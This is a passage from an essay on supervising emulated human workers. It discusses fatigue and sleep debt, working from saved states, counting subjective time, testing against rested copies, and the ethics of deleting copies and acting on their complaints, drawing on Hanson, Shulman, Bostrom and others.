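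Preventing an emulation from ever tiring would remove one cause of impairment without making the emulation a better judge of itself. Even the well-rested people tested by Sundelin and colleagues judged their own performance only a little better than chance, and a tireless emulation might do no better.

Suppose 20 of 100 emulations are impaired and all 100 say they are fine, so 80 are right. The designers then remove the need for sleep, and only two are impaired, by some fault unrelated to sleep. If all 100 still say they are fine, 98 are right, but their answers don't help the supervisor find the two impaired ones.

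## Deciding when an emulated worker should rest, be restored or stop

A tired human signaller can recover only by sleeping, but the operators of an emulated one could also stop it and restart from a state saved when it was fresh. This might solve much of the supervisor's problem, because a worker who never stays awake for long has little impairment to misjudge, provided the saved state is in fact fresh.

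### Working from a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites the Pennsylvania experiment, among other studies, as evidence that people's productivity varies a great deal with fatigue. He proposes that operators save an emulation regularly and find the state in which it works best. For each short task, they would run a copy of that state, delete the copy when it finished and give its computing power to another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times on tasks that take less than an hour.

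An emulated surgeon, for example, might need only one good night's sleep. The operators would save the surgeon's state the next day and start a copy from it for each day's patients. When the copy began to tire, they would let it finish the operation, delete it and start another for the next patient. This could go on for years, as long as no patient needed a surgeon who remembered the previous day.

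In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls such short-lived copies "spurs". He expects them to do most of the work in a world of emulations, often in tasks of about one subjective hour. He assumes that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it at about 1% a minute. He concludes from this that people need roughly a tenth of the workday for breaks, with not much more than an hour or two between them.

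A tenth is about right for the share of time spent on breaks. An hour's work lowers performance by 6%, and six minutes of rest restores it, so breaks take up six minutes in every 66, or 9%. Someone who works for ten minutes and rests for one also spends 9% of the time on breaks, but never falls more than 1% below their best. By this arithmetic shorter tasks are always better, so the reason for working a full hour must be something else, such as the time it takes to get into a task.

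Avoiding breaks would also raise output by only about 10%, while Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Most of that saving probably comes from not paying for nights and leisure. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, so operators would have to run an emulation with an ordinary life for 24 subjective hours to get 12 hours of work. They could delete a spur at the end of its shift.

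Hanson's rates describe tiredness that a short break can cure, not sleep loss. At those rates, 100 minutes of rest would restore anyone completely, but the drivers on short nights were still impaired after three nights of recovery. Replacing the surgeon every few hours would therefore prevent ordinary fatigue but would not remove a sleep debt already present in the saved state.

### Counting subjective hours

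In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, an emulation's sleep loss should build up in subjective time.

| Speed | Outside time for 14 subjective days | Subjective time between daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 67 hours | 5 days |
| 100 times | 3.4 hours | 100 days |
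| 1,000 times | 20 minutes | 2.7 years |

Hanson expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Even at 100 times, a supervisor who checked once a day could miss seven fortnights of short nights between visits. A limit on working hours would also fail if it were measured in real time. The nuclear plants' limit of 16 hours' work in any 24 would let an emulation running at 100 times human speed work for 1,600 subjective hours, or 67 subjective days, without a break.

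Operators may also change an emulation's speed during the day, so logging its subjective time requires multiplying each stretch of outside time by the speed during that stretch and adding the results. An emulation that runs for two hours at five times human speed and half an hour at 100 times has lived through 10 + 50 = 60 subjective hours.

Pausing an emulation doesn't rest it. Nothing in it changes while it is paused, so it neither tires nor recovers. A supervisor who pauses a worker at 6 p.m. and restarts it at 9 a.m. has given it no sleep, though fifteen hours have passed in the office. But pausing does make supervision easier, because software could pause the worker whenever its log reached a limit and keep it paused until a person was free to check on it.

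Sleep need not take long either. Hanson expects emulations to run faster during leisure than at work, and at 1,000 times human speed an eight-hour night takes 29 seconds. The night would cost about as much to compute as it would at a slower speed, because he expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. Operators could hardly cite a lack of time for sleep, but they would still have a financial reason to cut it short.

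### A procedure

Nobody has ever supervised an emulated worker, so the following procedure is an inference from the human experiments and the proposals above.

1. Choose the saved state by how well it performs after a long recovery, whatever it says about feeling rested.
2. Log the worker's subjective hours awake and asleep.
3. Test the worker at fixed subjective intervals, such as every four hours awake.
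4. Give rested copies the same test.
5. Decide before the shift which score will end it.
6. Ask the worker how it is doing before each test, and store the answer with the score.

The answers in step 6 aren't grounds for keeping a worker on duty, but they become more useful as the record grows. If a clerk rated their sleepiness at 4 on both day 2 and day 12, but had five lapses the first time and 14 the second, the supervisor would know how little a 4 means late in a run of short nights. Each person responds to sleep loss in much the same way each time, so one record might apply to many copies of the same clerk until their experiences made them too different.

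### A deficit that every copy inherits

The choice of saved state matters most, because every copy starts with that state's faults. The experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which kept people awake for nearly 33 hours at a time, shows how easily an operator could choose badly. The table gives the sleep-restricted participants' median reaction times on the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT).

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
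|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 hours awake | 256 ms | 278 ms | 291 ms |
| After 30 hours awake | 667 ms | 1,954 ms | 2,013 ms |

Two hours after waking, these people seemed nearly normal even in the third week. Eight others who had enough sleep responded no faster at that point (309 milliseconds in week 3). An operator who tested both groups then would have had no reason to prefer the well-rested one.

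The harm this does depends on how long the copies run. Performance stayed near normal for at least the first six hours after waking, so a copy that worked for an hour from such a state would probably do well. But if operators kept a whole team of copies working through the night in an emergency, all of them would start to fail at about the same time.

Operators could look for a hidden deficit by keeping a copy of the proposed state awake for 30 subjective hours and measuring how fast its performance declined. At 100 times human speed, this would take 18 minutes. The test should include the biological night, because Cohen and colleagues found that reactions were slowest at the equivalent of about 3 to 7 a.m. In the late afternoon, the body clock hid most of the effect of earlier sleep loss.

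For the same reason, late afternoon would be a good time to save the state that the copies will work from, once it has passed the test. If the state were saved at waking, a spur that lived for only an hour might be groggy for much of it. Cohen and colleagues waited two hours before the first test of each day to let this grogginess wear off.

One long night is not enough preparation. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, people who had slept too little for five nights had not fully recovered even after a night with ten hours in bed. People can also have a sleep debt without complaining of poor sleep. The 15 young men in *Estimating individual optimal sleep duration and potential sleep debt* reported no sleep problems and usually slept for 7.4 hours. When given 12 hours in bed, they slept for 10.6 hours on the first night and took until the fourth to settle near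 their eventual average of about 8.4.

Operators could watch for the same sign by letting the emulation sleep as long as it liked and saving it only once its nightly sleep had stopped getting shorter. This requires no judgement from the emulation. Few people would sleep well in the week before a scan that destroys their brain, so the emulation's first state would be a particularly poor one to save.

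Extra sleep may also make the copies more resilient. Guzzetti and Banks describe an experiment in which people spent either seven or ten hours in bed a night for a week, then three hours a night for another week. The ten-hour group was less impaired by the short nights and recovered faster.

The preparation would last nine subjective days, or 216 subjective hours, to match the number of long nights the young men had. At five times human speed and the LessWrong essay's prices, it would cost about $0.9 million to $3.5 million, but the operators would pay only once and every copy would benefit.

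### The rested copy as a control

Human experiments compare tired people with other people, or with themselves on another day, so they can't show exactly what short sleep has done to one person today. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* that copying would make clean experiments far easier, since someone could try a way of life on a copy and compare the results. A supervisor could test for fatigue this way by giving a tired clerk and a rested copy of that clerk the same 50 invoices. Both would have the same talent and training, and neither would have seen the invoices before.

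A single rested copy might do unusually well or badly by luck, so using about 20 would be better, with small random differences so that they don't all give identical answers. A worker as fit as the copies would be equally likely to finish in any of the 21 places, so it would come last only about 5% of the time. The supervisor could decide in advance to end the shift if the worker comes last.

That rule would produce some false alarms. With four tests a day for two weeks, a fit worker would come last two or three times. An unnecessary rest does little harm, but the supervisor should repeat the test with new invoices before doing anything that would erase the worker's memories.

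A more serious problem is that learning can mask exhaustion. After two weeks in the job, an exhausted clerk may still beat the rested copies because it knows the suppliers so well. Practice barely affects the PVT, but for other tests the operators could copy the current worker, let the copy sleep for several long nights, and then test both. The two would share every memory up to the moment of copying and differ mainly in how much they had slept. Four subjective days of recovery would take 58 minutes at 100 times human speed, and the rested copy could then take over the job without losing what the worker had learned before the copy was made.

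### Choosing between rest and restoration

The pattern of results can help a supervisor decide what to do.

| Result | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does worse than rested copies after long hours or short nights | Sleep loss | Let the worker sleep |
| Worker still does worse after several long nights | A lasting change since the state was saved | Restore an earlier state and look for the cause |
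| Rested copies do worse than they did when first tested | A fault in the software or the stored state | Stop every copy |
| Worker reports distress, whatever its scores | Unknown | Stop the work and find out why |

The supervisor should usually try sleep first, because it preserves what the worker has learned. If an earlier state has to be restored, there should be plenty to choose from, as Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes. The supervisor should choose the last state saved after a full recovery. The latest copy that passes the test would be nearly as tired as the worker who failed, and would soon fail too.

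The supervisor could also use the archive to decide which work to check. A 40-hour archive would contain 480 states. By testing the middle one and then repeatedly halving the stretch that remained, the supervisor could find where the decline began in about nine tests. The result would be approximate, because alertness rises and falls with the body clock and lapses are partly random. But the supervisor might then need to recheck only the last 15 hours of invoices instead of all 40.

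Restoring a worker to an earlier state erases everything it has learned since. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that working from brief copies of a single version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks would each learn something useful, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind.

For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state once the emulation has learned what it needs. But a clerk who has just spent ten hours reading files is also more tired, and every copy made from that state would start out tired too. The operators would do better to let the clerk sleep before saving the new state.

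Written notes could replace some of the lost memories, but reading them takes time. Suppose an emulation works for 12 of every 24 hours of running time that its operators pay for. A copy restarted for each 12-hour shift is more productive per hour of running time only if it spends less than six hours of the shift catching up. If each shift adds notes that take 15 minutes to read, catching up takes six hours after 24 shifts, and restarting loses its advantage.

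The notes may also be wrong. A tired clerk who missed six bad records won't list them in the handover, and a fresh copy may trust the notes more than it should because they are in its own style.

### Poor judgement and shared blind spots

Short reaction tests don't measure a worker's judgement. Supervisors could check it by mixing invoices with known errors into the ordinary work. They could also put a copy through a whole simulated shift, which would be much closer to the real job than pressing a button for three minutes. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasionally enter simulations that they can't tell from reality at the time. A signaller could then spend two quiet hours at a simulated panel before a fault appeared, without knowing that it was a test.

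Asking other copies for their opinion would help much less. If a hundred copies have worked the same hours from the same saved state, they probably share the same beliefs about how well they cope. The supervisor therefore learns little more from hearing all of them say they are fit than from hearing one say it.

A rested copy would be a better judge than a tired one, but it would still have the original person's standards and blind spots. Hanson expects emulations to trust copies of themselves more than people trust their families, which could make this problem worse. An emulation of somebody else would be a more useful inspector. Bostrom and Shulman describe an inspector that has full access to a computer, reports whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memories. A similar inspector could check a worker's condition without passing on the worker's private thoughts, though it would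 need a good test of fatigue.

### Deleting copies and hearing complaints

Shulman acknowledges that his method would delete enormous numbers of short-lived emulations, and that those who cared about their own survival would rather escape, but he thinks others might accept it. Some people believe that what matters in survival is the continuation of their memories and character, so losing a copy made last night might seem no worse to them than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey he cites, a little over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

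Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg says an emulation that is destroyed and restored from a backup suffers a "partial death", which doesn't seem as bad as an ordinary death.

These comparisons are more persuasive when restoring a worker erases an hour of its life than when it erases months. If a supervisor checks a worker running at 100 times human speed once a day, finds it impaired and restores yesterday's state, the worker loses 100 days of its life, including any friendships it made in that time. More frequent checks would reduce this loss and also catch impaired work sooner.

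Consent helps, but Bostrom and Shulman argue that it isn't enough. They think no emulation capable of informed consent should work without giving it, but they warn that one unusually compliant person could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass. Karnofsky suggests a gentler arrangement in which temporary copies retire to a pleasant virtual life and run very slowly, which costs little. This seems clearly better than deletion if the operators can be trusted to keep the computers running.

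Some of the safety checks also raise ethical objections. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a company's efforts to make an imaginary emulation called Emma safe, and argue that such efforts could easily involve wrongful destruction, systematic deception and suffering. Keeping a copy awake for 30 hours to see when it breaks down might well make it suffer, and an unannounced simulation deceives it. The emulation could agree to both beforehand, and operators could run the long test once for each saved state instead of once for each copy. Bradley and Saad want people to settle such questions before creating minds like Emma's.

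A report of distress deserves more weight than a report of fitness, because "I feel terrible" describes a feeling, and a good reaction time doesn't show that the description is wrong. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, Sandberg thinks people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A supervisor who ignores a true complaint may leave somebody in misery, which is worse than losing a little time by stopping work over a mistaken one.

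Operators could also erase complaints by accident. If a worker says at hour ten that it can't bear any more, and the operators restore its state from hour zero, the new copy is cheerful and remembers nothing. Ten hours later it may say the same thing. Operators therefore need to keep complaints in a record that restoring the worker can't erase, and somebody has to read the complaints from all the copies together.

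Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If they are right, a thousand identical complaints from copies of one worker would mean a thousand minds in distress, even though the complaints may be hardly better evidence about the working conditions than a single one.
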